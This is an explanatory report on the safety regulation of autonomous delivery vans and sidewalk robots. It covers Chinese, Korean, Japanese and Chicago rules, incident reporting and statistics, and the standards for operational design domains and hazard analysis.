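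### Newer tests add some hazards and drop others

Beijing began work on a more detailed test standard in 2024. In the drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分：无人配送车》北京市地方标准编制说明*, the city's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) explains that some vehicles pass a scenario on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single run cannot fully prove performance. The consultation draft from the city's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第2部分*, would require three successful runs. A van that gets a scenario right half the time would pass 12.5 percent of the time, or 23 percent with one retest.

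An industry association in Jiangsu province published its own test standard in December 2025, *无人驾驶配送装备运行安全测试规范*, with Zelos among the drafters. The three lists differ in what they ask for:

| | Beijing, 2023 | Beijing draft | Jiangsu, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per scenario | 1 | 3 | 3, or 2 if both succeed |
| Night tests | None | All driving scenarios | None specified |
| Rain tests | None | Perception only | Optional |
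| Roadworks | A sign | None | A fenced area |
| Smallest obstacle | None specified | 20-centimeter cube | 50-centimeter cone |

The Beijing draft replaces the roadworks sign with plain obstacles. One is at least 2 meters long, 1 meter wide and 30 centimeters high, and another is a 20-centimeter cube in the middle of the bicycle lane. This is a good way to deal with an incomplete list of hazards, because a van that avoids anything of a given size doesn't need to identify it. The change should help with a fallen scooter, although a scooter has wheels and handlebars that stick out and a cube doesn't. It doesn't help with flat hazards such as wet concrete, and it removes the test of whether the van responds to a construction sign.

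The Jiangsu standard handles roadworks better. The van must not touch the works area or its fences, so driving across concrete inside the fence would be a failure even if the van hit nothing. The rule protects the works area without requiring the van to recognize what is there, but it depends on someone putting up a fence.

Jiangsu's test of minimal risk is more puzzling. The standard defines a minimal risk strategy as a measure such as pulling over and switching on warning lights. But in the test, fences block the whole bicycle lane, and the van is supposed to signal that it is outside its operational design domain and continue through a temporary passage or the neighboring car lane at no more than 10 kilometers per hour. Driving around is often better than blocking the road, but a van that has correctly detected that it is outside its domain is relying on abilities its designers didn't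 plan for. It would be clearer to include such detours in the domain and test them as normal driving.

Both lists also include assumptions about how other people move. In one Beijing scenario, a pedestrian walks toward the van in a fenced bicycle lane and steps around it when they are within 5 meters of each other. The drafting notes justify this on the grounds that people usually make way for a delivery van. A wheelchair user may have no room to do so, as happened on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh. In Jiangsu's school-zone test, a van in a bicycle lane must stop for people who cross, but for no more than five seconds. Someone walking at half a meter per second needs seven seconds to cross a lane 3.5 meters wide. If the tester uses nobody that slow, the test won't show whether the van would wait.

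According to the drafting notes, the group chose the five-second limit for software faults in discussion, based on what the participating companies' technology could do. This makes the standard practical, but it doesn't show that five seconds is safe.

### National rules since April 2026

On April 14, 2026, three ministries started a nationwide campaign in which local authorities were to inspect their own testing programs "in light of recent safety events", according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Xinhua doesn't identify the events or mention delivery vans. Such a review can find hazards that no list contains, because it starts from what has gone wrong. The campaign didn't prevent the wrong-way van in Xi'an or the ride on a van's roof in Zhengzhou, both of which came to light four months later.

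A public security standard, GA/T 2388-2026, took effect on July 1. Its title, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用安全通行规范*, refers to safe road use by "intelligent connected vehicles" during testing and demonstration. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which doesn't bind companies unless another rule refers to it. The effective date comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official texts.

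The standard probably applies to delivery vans, because Beijing's draft treats them as intelligent connected vehicles. The title of the business news article that gave Shenzhen's July accident figures also linked the vans to a new rule from the Ministry of Public Security.

The mandatory national standard due in July 2027, GB 44721-2026, probably doesn't cover most delivery vans. It applies to motor vehicles in categories M (passenger) and N (goods), according to *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, while Beijing manages its delivery vans as non-motor vehicles. Several cities also have separate rules for "functional" driverless vehicles, which include delivery vans. It is less clear whether the standard excludes larger models such as Dongfeng's trucks, which look much more like category N vehicles than non-motor vehicles.

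If this reading is right, requirements that would help with unlisted hazards won't apply to the vans. The mandatory standard requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout a product's life and to combine simulation with tests on closed sites and public roads. Simulation lets manufacturers try thousands of odd situations with little effort, whereas Beijing's list has 36 situations to test physically.

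Shanghai, unlike Beijing, sets a time limit for responding to a stopped vehicle. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that, under rules in force since October 30, 2026, a company must send staff to an immobilized driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. The rules cover intelligent connected vehicles, and it is unclear whether they extend to delivery vans. The limit seems reasonable for a blocked lane but too long for a rail crossing. In Miami, the Coco robot had reportedly stood on the tracks for 15 minutes when the train hit it.

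### Certification in South Korea and notification in Japan

Since November 2023, South Korea's law on intelligent robots has allowed outdoor robots of up to 500 kilograms and 15 kilometers per hour to use sidewalks if they pass a safety certification with 16 test items. Like Beijing's tests, the certification is a fixed list, so both can miss hazards that their drafters didn't think of.

Japan relies more on the operator. Under its amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, a company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before using a remotely operated robot. The robot may be at most 120 centimeters long, 70 wide and 120 high, must have an emergency stop device, and may not exceed 6 kilometers per hour. Notification is quicker than a permit, but it gives officials less chance to find a problem before the robot is on the street.

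The Japanese speed limit protects people from unlisted hazards as well as listed ones, because a slow robot does less damage whatever it hits. Beijing's limits work the same way. A fully loaded van there weighs at most 950 kilograms and has about 8,200 joules of kinetic energy at top speed. Dongguan's draft would allow 3,300 kilograms at 45 kilometers per hour, or about 258,000 joules, 31 times as much. The draft adds tests with a sudden obstacle by day and by night, but these cover only some of the hazards that the extra weight and speed make worse.

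## Chicago's pilot permit and what incident reports can show

Beijing and Jiangsu try to find hazards before a van reaches the street, while Chicago relies more on finding them afterwards. Chicago let two companies run sidewalk robots among pedestrians under a temporary permit, and it collects reports from companies and residents while the robots operate.

### A temporary permit with an end date

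Chicago licenses the robots under its Emerging Business Permit, which exists for businesses that fit none of the city's ordinary license categories. The licensing code therefore already provides for businesses it doesn't list, through a short permit with special conditions and an end date. *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (McDevitt, 2025) explains that the city reserves the permit for activities that could endanger the public and need closer regulation than an ordinary license provides.

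Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced the robot ordinance in July 2022, and the council approved it that year. It allows robots on sidewalks and crosswalks only in zones the permit rules specify, and leaves the detailed terms to city officials. The transportation department wanted to know whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022).

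Coco began deliveries in Chicago in late 2024, and Serve followed in September 2025. By February 2026, each company had 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). In March, Serve alone was sending out about 75 a day, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026).

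The city designed the permit to last two years without renewal. Coco's permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025, which implies that it started in mid-2023 and that Coco made deliveries only in the last six months or so. An alderman proposed renewing it for two years, and a city spokesperson told McDevitt that this would give Coco and the city more time to test the business. The council evidently agreed, because the pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it.

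The end date works like a safe stop for the whole program, because the robots have to leave if the council does nothing, and nobody has to prove that they are dangerous. But the council can move the date before much evidence has come in, as it did with the 2025 renewal. It does not appear to have voted on the program's future between September and early December 2026. Serve expanded to the South Side about six months before the pilot is due to end, adding an area that has more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News.

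The clearest limit on the robots so far came from a survey. In February 2026, Alderman Daniel La Spata announced that neither company would expand in the 1st Ward, because 83.7 percent of residents who responded strongly disagreed with the plan. Coco kept its existing area east of Wood Street. People who dislike the robots are more likely to answer such a survey, so the share among all residents may be lower. But a survey can record any objection, including one that no incident form covers.

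### Company reports, 311 and a petition

Coco and Serve send monthly reports to the city's transportation department and its business affairs and consumer protection department, which run the pilot. The permit terms require the companies to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. For 2025, they reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles (48,000 kilometers) of sidewalk travel, according to Government Technology. City records list a Coco robot that ended up in a canal in July and three Serve robots that someone apparently flipped over in December.

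Several of the handful of reported incidents may therefore involve harm to the robots. A company is unlikely to miss these because it has to fetch the robot, but it can easily be unaware of a pedestrian who stepped into the road to get past one.

Companies and pedestrians can also disagree about what counts as an injury. A 33-year-old man from Lincoln Park said that in the fall of 2025 he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim. If a company judges injuries from its own video, it may leave out some that a doctor would record.

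In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to 311, its non-emergency request service. Residents can use it to report any concern, even if there was no collision. Kenneth Meyer, the business affairs commissioner when the city planned the pilot, had said that officials would check 311 complaints and would probably assess the pilot midway, according to Supply Chain Dive. Coco had been operating for about a year when the city added the category, and earlier complaints about robots would have been harder to find among those about sidewalks blocked by other things.

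Josh Robertson's petition to pause the program has an optional field for incidents. The field had drawn more than 350 entries by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and about 850 by mid-February. No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), the petition's page, put the total above 900 on February 17, 2026. Some entries describe collisions, blocked sidewalks or robots in the way of emergency vehicles, but others only express worries about surveillance, so the total is not a count of incidents.

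The growth in entries is hard to interpret too. Between December 8 and mid-February, the petition gained roughly 1,050 signatures and 500 incident entries, about one entry for every two signatures, up from about one for every seven before that. Robots may have caused more trouble in the snow. But news coverage may also have attracted people with incidents to report, and earlier signers may have come back to add theirs.

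| | Company reports | 311 category | Petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Coco and Serve | Any resident | People who sign |
| What counts | Injuries and some other events | Any concern | Whatever the signer enters |
| What the public sees | A few cases in the press | No count in news coverage | Totals and selected quotations |
| What it tends to miss | Harm the company doesn't notice | People who don't know about it | People who had trouble but don't want a pause |

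The petition is weak evidence of how often robots hurt people, but it shows a harm that injury reports omit. Its early responses most often described obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk.

The city could also compare the lists to estimate how many incidents appear on none of them. Biologists use this method to count animals that they catch and release twice:

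N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here *n*₁ is the number of incidents that companies report, *n*₂ is the number that residents report, and *m* is the number on both lists. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies report 10 incidents, that residents report 60 that the city can confirm, and that 5 incidents are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 120 incidents. The two lists together contain only 65, so 55 have gone unreported.

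The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious injuries tend to appear on both, so the formula will probably underestimate the total. Matching the reports also takes work, though Serve makes it easier by giving each robot a name that a resident can write down.

### Reporting rules in other places

Los Angeles requires companies to renew their sidewalk robot permits every year and can adjust the requirements at each renewal, according to the city transportation department's *Final Personal Delivery Devices PDD Rules and Guidelines*. If new hazards come to light evenly over the permit term, the average wait for the next renewal is six months under a one-year permit and a year under a two-year permit. However, Chicago's officials set the detailed terms without a council vote, so they may be able to change them sooner.

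Journalist Jason Koebler asked San Francisco's mayor's office, city attorney, board of supervisors and sheriff for incident reports about Serve's robots, and all four replied that they had no matching documents (Koebler, in *Serve delivery robot reports*). Their replies don't show that no incidents occurred. The city's public works department, which has handled permits for sidewalk robots, was not among the four.

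Federal crash-reporting rules probably don't cover robots made for sidewalks. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required the companies it names to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. The order covers motor vehicles, and federal law limits that term to vehicles made primarily for public streets, roads and highways.

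The Coco 2 is a harder case because it can also use streets and bike lanes. But NHTSA has long excluded vehicles that cannot exceed 20 miles (32 kilometers) per hour and look clearly different from ordinary traffic, so it would probably exclude the Coco 2 too. A sidewalk robot could therefore injure someone on a crosswalk without the injury appearing in federal data on automated vehicles.

### A robot that reversed into a pedestrian

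A police report can contain much more detail than a complaint form. On the morning of September 22, 2023, a Starship robot knocked down a parking employee outside a garage at Arizona State University in Tempe. Van Buhler (2023), the officer who responded, interviewed her, and a police analyst reviewed footage from two cameras. Their accounts give this sequence:

1. The robot started west across the garage entrance, stopped after about 4 feet (1.2 meters), and reversed to where it had started as a car tried to enter.
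2. Someone leaving the garage walked in front of the robot, which stayed still.
3. The robot set off west again. The employee waited for it to pass and began to cross behind it. It suddenly reversed, hit her, and kept reversing as she fell on her back.
4. It drove forward several feet, then reversed toward her again as she lay on the ground. It stopped before touching her.
5. It left in starts and stops, and a car entering the garage almost hit it.

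The woman had pain in her lower back, a fresh cut about 10 centimeters long near her elbow, and trouble walking. She declined an ambulance, and a colleague offered to take her to the campus medical center.

The robot had an obvious reason to reverse the first time: a car was coming. When it reversed again and hit the woman, Van Buhler saw no car trying to enter and nothing else in front of the robot. The software may have detected a car that wasn't there and repeated a maneuver that had worked a minute or two before. That would explain why the robot reversed, but not why it failed to detect a person right behind it.

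Reversing can be the best way for a robot to clear a police scene or a curb ramp, and a designer might assume that the ground it has just crossed is still empty. In Tempe, the woman was on that ground because she had waited for the robot to go by, as a careful pedestrian would.

The cameras could not show whether software or a remote operator was driving. Starship's own data might have shown this, but the company said its footage would take about 24 hours to become available after the robots returned to their dock. The police closed the case the same morning, and the report they released in July 2026 contains no follow-up on Starship's footage. A Starship contact asked for the woman's details so he could offer her insurance information and "promo codes".

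The officers filed the case under "Injured/Ill Person" and noted that there was no crime, so a search of police records for traffic collisions would probably have missed it. By July 2026 the woman had sued Starship, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The lawsuit made the case much easier to find, almost three years after the incident.

Summaries in incident databases are easier to search but can introduce errors. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news articles. One entry, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, attributes several harms to Serve and Coco robots, including blocked sidewalks, property damage, and a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone.

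The cyclist appears to be the New Jersey man who, as Cortright (2026) reported in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly struck him on his bike. The OECD entry is also inconsistent, because its summary lists injuries but its explanation refers to humanoid robots and states that no harm has occurred yet. A researcher who counted injuries by city from such entries could easily get the count for Los Angeles wrong.

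### One crash in a million miles

After its robot hit the bus shelter in March 2026, Coco said the crash was the first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. A later statement, which GRASP Lab quotes, called it "the first incident of this kind". Neither claim covers the robot in the canal or the one that a train destroyed in Miami, but a reader could take the later wording to mean that Coco's robots have one serious incident per million miles.

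Even for shelters, one crash leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. To calculate the plausible range, let *m* be the average number of such crashes in a million miles. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a 95 percent confidence interval runs between the solutions of two equations:

1 − exp(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.03

exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.6

The chance of seeing at least one crash would be 2.5 percent at the lower value, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 2.5 percent at the upper value.

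The average over Coco's whole fleet may also be misleading for Chicago. Suppose Coco and Serve had driven 50,000 miles there by the time of the two shelter crashes. If their robots hit an average of one shelter per million miles, the chance of two or more crashes in that distance would be about 0.1 percent. The mileage is a guess, and choosing a city because it has just had two crashes makes them look more surprising than they are. But the result suggests that the risk was higher in Chicago, perhaps because the robots there pass more glass.

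The rate for all incidents is much higher than the rate for shelters. If the "handful" that the companies reported for 2025 was five, the rate was about 170 incidents per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 50 to 390. The rate would be higher if the city counted obstructions.

A fleet can also have few incidents of each type and still have a high chance of a new type. If robots could get into 20 kinds of trouble, and each kind happened on average once every two million miles, a fleet would have about ten incidents in a million miles. These would fall into about eight types, so the company could truthfully describe eight of the ten as the first of their kind. The 12 or so types that had not happened yet would account for roughly 60 percent of future incidents.

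If a type of event has not occurred in *D* miles, its rate is below about 3/*D* with 95 percent confidence, which for a million miles means three per million. This limit applies only to a type named in advance. The 12 unseen types in the example have a combined rate of six per million miles, twice the limit, because they were grouped together only after none of them had occurred. Outside the example, nobody knows how many unseen types there are.

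A company could estimate the risk of new types of incident with Good's formula, which divides the number of incidents that are the only one of their type by the total number recorded. It would need a record of every incident, including minor ones. Outsiders can't make the estimate if the company publishes the count for one type at a time, as Coco did.

Even a complete incident log may omit some harms, because they involve no event that anyone would think to log. In October 2026, two Chicago customers sued Coco and Serve, alleging that the companies' robots scanned their faces and hands without consent when the customers collected their food (Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*). The complaints also allege that the robots scan people they pass on the sidewalk. Both companies deny the allegations. If the allegations are true, the harm occurred during deliveries that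 the companies recorded as successful.

### Kinetic energy, falls and car trips

The companies' main safety argument is that robots are much less dangerous than the cars they replace. Vignesh Ram of Serve has said that the robots have a short range, move slowly and carry a small fraction of a car's kinetic energy, according to Particle News' *Chicago petition seeks pause on sidewalk delivery robots as city reviews safety*. Serve also told Axios that its robots help replace the two-ton cars that handle about 90 percent of last-mile deliveries.

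A Coco robot at 5 miles per hour has about 110 joules of kinetic energy, and a two-ton car at 25 miles (40 kilometers) per hour has about a thousand times as much. A car at that speed can kill a pedestrian, but a sidewalk robot is very unlikely to do so by impact alone.

But much of the energy in a sidewalk injury can come from the person's own fall. When someone who weighs 70 kilograms falls over and their center of mass drops by 0.8 meters, the fall releases

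70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

or about five times the energy of the moving robot. The employee in Tempe landed on her back after a robot at low speed knocked her over. A robot can even cause a fall when it has no kinetic energy at all. Anthony Jonas, who may be the man from Lincoln Park, told CBS News that he turned a corner in Chicago, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. He needed stitches. The flag is there to make the robot easier to see.

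Robots may not injure fewer people per mile than cars do. If one person was injured in Chicago's 30,000 robot miles in 2025, the 95 percent interval for the injury rate runs from about 0.8 to 190 per million miles. The rate for American road traffic in 2022 was about 0.75, according to federal statistics. The comparison is rough because the road figure includes freeways and leaves out many injuries not reported to the police. Cars also cause far more severe injuries, so the companies' argument is stronger for deaths and serious injuries than for injuries in general.

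It also depends on how many car trips the robots replace, since a robot that replaces a bicycle courier takes no car off the road. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, told WBEZ Chicago that a burrito without a robot would arrive "in a car or a truck or something else". In central Chicago, a bicycle courier might bring it instead. Cut Cats, a local bicycle courier service, has worked with more than 85 restaurants and businesses.

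The city could measure this in the 1st Ward, where Coco serves the area east of Wood Street but not the rest. Delivery apps record whether a car, bicycle or robot carried each order, so officials could compare short trips in the two areas. The neighborhoods may differ in other ways, but a large difference in car trips would be good evidence for the companies' claim.

Residents who oppose the robots mostly don't dispute the physics. Robertson objects that his family had to step out of a robot's way in a space meant for pedestrians. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian advocacy group, points out that before the robots came, no vehicles in the city crashed through bus shelters from the sidewalk. La Spata has asked what the city and its residents gain from them.

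Their objection is partly about who bears the risk. Delivery cars endanger people in and around the road, and replacing them with robots moves some of the burden to people on the sidewalk, including those who can't easily step aside. The total harm could fall even if a wheelchair user is worse off. Counting car trips would therefore answer only half of the question the transportation department asked in 2022. For the other half, the city would have to measure how often robots block people or make them change course, for example by filming a random sample of sidewalks. The film would also show people who were inconvenienced but never filled out a complaint form.

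## Standards for describing where a robot may operate

Incident reports help a city only after a robot has encountered a hazard. Before deployment, engineers write down the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate, and standards bodies have published a shared vocabulary for describing those conditions. They designed it with road vehicles in mind, so it suits delivery vans fairly well but sidewalk robots less well.

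### The taxonomy in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

The British PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 version in March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503.

Both standards sort operating conditions into three branches:

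- **Scenery** stays in place. It includes zones, the drivable area, junctions, rail crossings, buildings, bollards and temporary structures such as roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The road surface belongs to the drivable area. PAS 1883 lists these attributes for it:

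| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Type | Loose (gravel, earth, sand), segmented (concrete slabs, granite setts, cobblestones), uniform (asphalt) |
| Damage | Cracks, potholes, ruts, swells |
| Condition | Icy, flooded, mirage, snow, standing water, wet, contaminated (leaves, oil, mud, rocks) |

The table doesn't list concrete that hasn't hardened. Crops could count as contamination, but BSI explains that surface conditions matter because they affect how the vehicle handles and what its sensors detect. That explanation doesn't cover grain that a van can drive over safely but would ruin.

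BSI distinguishes flooding from standing water mainly by cause. A road floods when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, while standing water tends to collect in a dip. An underpass is a dip with drains, so water there could count as either. A van's sensors can't determine the cause, which matters less than the depth.

PAS 1883 includes shared spaces and pedestrian crossings, but it has no attribute for a curb ramp or for the width a robot leaves for other people. A company could therefore describe its sidewalk robot's domain using every attribute on the list without covering what went wrong in Pittsburgh.

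ISO doesn't claim that its taxonomy is complete, and it accepts that in practice a description "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the place where the vehicle will work. ISO calls the conditions in that place the target operational domain. When those conditions go beyond the design domain, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as a maneuver that ends in a safe stop.

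Companies can also add attributes. A draft that ISO (2022) circulated for comment requires them to justify each addition, put it in the right branch and supply an objective way to measure it. The thickness of material covering a road is easy to measure objectively, but it is much harder to measure whether somebody would mind a van driving over that material.

### Permissive and restrictive descriptions

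A permissive description includes everything except what its author excludes. A restrictive description includes only what its author allows, according to *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025). If *E* is the set of excluded conditions and *A* the set of allowed ones, then

permissive: inside the domain unless the conditions are in *E*

restrictive: inside the domain only if the conditions are in *A*

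If a taxonomy were complete, the choice between listing allowed conditions and listing excluded ones would be a matter of convenience. For example, if a road could have only 14 surface conditions, excluding four would be the same as allowing the other ten. The two kinds of list differ when a robot encounters a condition that isn't among the 14.

ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers that writes standards for simulation and testing, recommends the restrictive form as the overall default. Its concept paper quotes a British project's argument that an unforeseen condition is clearly outside a restrictive domain, since nobody can have designed the vehicle to handle it, but that its status is unclear under a permissive description. ASAM still considers the permissive form useful for very broad domains and lets authors mix allowances and exclusions in individual statements.

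ISO 34503 has a separate clause on the type of definition mode, and another of its rules makes part of any description permissive. Under the draft's wording, a company that allows a broad attribute must ensure that all of that attribute's predefined sub-attributes are inside the domain too, even if it doesn't mention them. PAS 1883 has a similar rule. A company that allows "rainfall" without limiting it has therefore claimed that its van can handle a cloudburst of more than 100 millimeters per hour. If the van can handle only light rain, the company has to specify that.

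*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture for farm machines. Attributes that a description doesn't mention are outside the domain, but unmentioned sub-attributes of a mentioned attribute are inside. This keeps descriptions short, though it also lets a company claim a larger domain by wording its description vaguely. ISO's draft limits this by including only "predefined" sub-attributes. Unhardened concrete isn't a predefined sub-attribute of anything, so a company that allows all road surfaces hasn't automatically included it.

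Published examples show that a description can easily leave gaps. BSI gives one from the Capri project, which tested driverless pods in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Neither the checklist nor the written version mentions surface contamination, which in BSI's taxonomy includes leaves. A permissive reading, which allows anything unlisted, would let the pods drive over any amount of leaves, oil or mud, while a restrictive reading, which prohibits anything unlisted, would require them to stop for fallen leaves.

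The two versions of the Capri description also differ on snow and standing water. The checklist allows them in "small depths only", while the written version allows them without giving a depth. ASAM recommends stating numerical limits in either mode, because "allowed" without a limit can mean any amount.

### One delivery van described both ways

Suppose that an engineer who has never thought about wet concrete or drying crops describes a small delivery van. The permissive description might be:

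*The van may operate anywhere except on motorways, rail crossings, gravel, earth, sand, ice or snow, in water deeper than 5 centimeters, or in rain above 10 millimeters per hour.*

The restrictive one might be:

*The van may operate only on minor roads and in bicycle lanes, on asphalt or concrete that is dry, wet or under at most 5 centimeters of water, and in rain up to 10 millimeters per hour.*

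| Hazard | Permissive | Restrictive | What the van must perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet concrete | Inside | Outside, but only by intention | That the surface hasn't hardened |
| Flooded underpass | Outside | Outside | The depth of the water ahead |
| Crops on the road | Inside | Outside | That something covers the pavement |

Wet concrete exposes a weakness in the restrictive form. The engineer allowed concrete and wet surfaces, meaning a finished road after rain, but a freshly poured slab literally meets both conditions. An investigator would probably conclude that the slab was outside the domain, yet the van would keep going if its perception software labeled the slab "concrete, wet".

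The flooded underpass is outside both domains because the engineer thought of deep water, but the van still has to measure the depth before driving in. A detailed map could help because it records the height of the road under the water. If the road descends at 5 percent, the water is 5 centimeters deep one meter past its edge. To stop there, a van that needs two meters to brake would have to start braking at least a meter before the water. A van without such a map would need another way to estimate the depth.

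The restrictive form helps most with crops on the road. The van only has to detect that the surface ahead doesn't look like asphalt or concrete, without recognizing grain, and a fleet has plenty of images of ordinary pavement to train on. The van would also stop for harmless things, such as a flattened cardboard box.

A formal version of the problem shows why the choice of form can't replace perception. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents the conditions at one time and place as a list of measured values:

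(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

The van checks whether this list of *n* values falls inside its domain. If a wet slab and a finished road produce the same values, any rule that uses only those values must treat them alike, including a rule written in restrictive form. To distinguish them, the van needs another measurement or a more accurate one.

BSI requires the driving system to monitor the attributes of its domain, and ISO's draft requires it to determine their values in near real time. But both leave the detailed monitoring requirements out of scope. A company can therefore follow the taxonomy without showing how reliably its runtime detection software detects that the van has left the permitted surface.

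A narrow description also takes the van out of service more often. If a domain has 20 independent attributes and each stays within its limits 99.5 percent of the time, all 20 do so only

0.995²⁰ ≈ 90 percent

of the time. The van would be outside its domain for about a tenth of its working hours, and each exit might mean a stop in somebody's way. That gives companies a respectable reason, as well as a commercial one, to write broad descriptions.

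### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that cause danger even though nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers limits in sensors and algorithms as well as foreseeable misuse. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the van waits at a red light | Area 2: low sun blinds the van's camera |
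| **Unknown** | Area 4: the van safely passes a kind of market stall it has never met | Area 3: people climb onto the van's roof, before anyone has thought of it |

Developers first analyze the system to find conditions that could trigger dangerous behavior. They then improve the design or narrow the operating domain, and test whether the risk from the known hazardous scenarios is now acceptable. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as randomized simulation and long drives on real roads. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, where developers can address it. After release, they keep watching for new scenarios, such as the people riding on the Neolix van in Zhengzhou.

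Driving finds common hazards much faster than rare ones. If there are *N* unknown types of hazard and a van meets each at a rate of *r* per kilometer, the expected number still unseen after *D* kilometers is

N × exp(−rD)

Suppose there are 100 types of hazard that each occur once in 10,000 kilometers. After 50,000 kilometers of testing, fewer than one of them, on average, would remain unseen. Of another 100 types that each occur once in a million kilometers, about 95 would remain unseen. A van would still encounter one of these unseen types about once every 10,500 kilometers.

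The formula also assumes that someone notices each hazard on the first encounter, which may not happen with a wet slab.

ISO 21448 has a more basic limit for the cases in China. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, a definition taken from ISO 26262, an older standard on electronic faults in cars. A ruined slab or a spoiled harvest isn't a harm under that definition, so a van that causes one may count as behaving safely. The method and its four areas work just as well for property, but a company has to widen the definition first.

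### Safety cases and sidewalk behavior

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. Besides working through the standard's long lists of things to consider, the developer has to explain how it will handle gaps in its knowledge and learn from surprises after deployment. An independent assessor reviews the argument.

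Developers have to track safety performance indicators, measurements that can disprove a claim in the safety case. A van company might claim that its vans cause at most one substantiated complaint of property damage per 100,000 kilometers. If the claim were true and complaints arrived independently, the chance of four or more in that distance would be about 2 percent. Four complaints would therefore be a good reason to reopen the safety case.

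An indicator like this can reveal an unlisted hazard because it counts outcomes, so nobody has to predict that the complaints will concern concrete or crops. It works only if people know where to complain, which Beijing's measures don't ensure. The developer also chooses many of its own indicators, and a company that counted only collisions would again miss a case like the slab.

ISO/TS 4448, a series of documents on what ISO calls public-area mobile robots, covers how robots should behave around pedestrians, signal with light and sound, and share sidewalks and curbs with other users. The road standards leave these topics out, but for a sidewalk robot they matter at least as much as the type of pavement.

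The robot on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh needed a rule about behavior, which a list of surfaces and weather can't provide. A road taxonomy can be extended to include curb ramps, but marking them as allowed or not allowed wouldn't be enough. A sidewalk robot has to use ramps to cross the street, so the rule needs to let it pass over them but not wait there.

### Turning a hazard analysis into driving limits

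A written description doesn't restrain a vehicle by itself. *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a way to turn a hazard analysis into limits that software enforces while a robot drives. The August paper covers sidewalk robots, robotaxis and road-maintenance robots. It defines a safety envelope as the range of conditions in which a robot can safely interact with its surroundings.

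The method has four main steps:

1. Engineers list the assets that need protection, the ways each could be exposed to danger, and the resulting hazard scenarios.
2. A simulator generates many versions of each scenario. At an intersection, for example, it might vary the weather, the traffic and the parked vehicles that block the view, from completely safe situations to ones near the limit.
3. A machine-learning model trains on these versions and learns to estimate how close the robot is to violating a safety constraint.
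4. During driving, supervising software checks each command against the envelope. It can change or reject the command, or hand control to a simpler backup controller when the estimated margin gets too small.

The envelope combines three kinds of constraint. Symbolic constraints are rules, such as yielding to pedestrians. Spatial constraints turn the rules into distances and times. In the paper's example, the robot must keep at least half a meter to the side of a pedestrian and stop before the crosswalk if the pedestrian is within two seconds of arriving. Dynamic constraints cover what the brakes, motors and tires can physically do. A state is safe only if it satisfies all three:

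safe = symbolic ∩ spatial ∩ dynamic

The paper's method for changing a command is projection, a technique taken from other researchers. Projection usually means replacing a command with the nearest one the limits allow. If the planner's command is 1.2 meters per second and the envelope allows at most 0.8, the robot drives at 0.8.

This could help with hazards on the list. The robot would slow down as its margin shrank, before an emergency, and engineers could trace each limit to the hazard that justified it. But Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no test results and are still building a proof of concept in simulation, so the abstract's claim that the method can "guarantee safe urban mobility" is much too strong.

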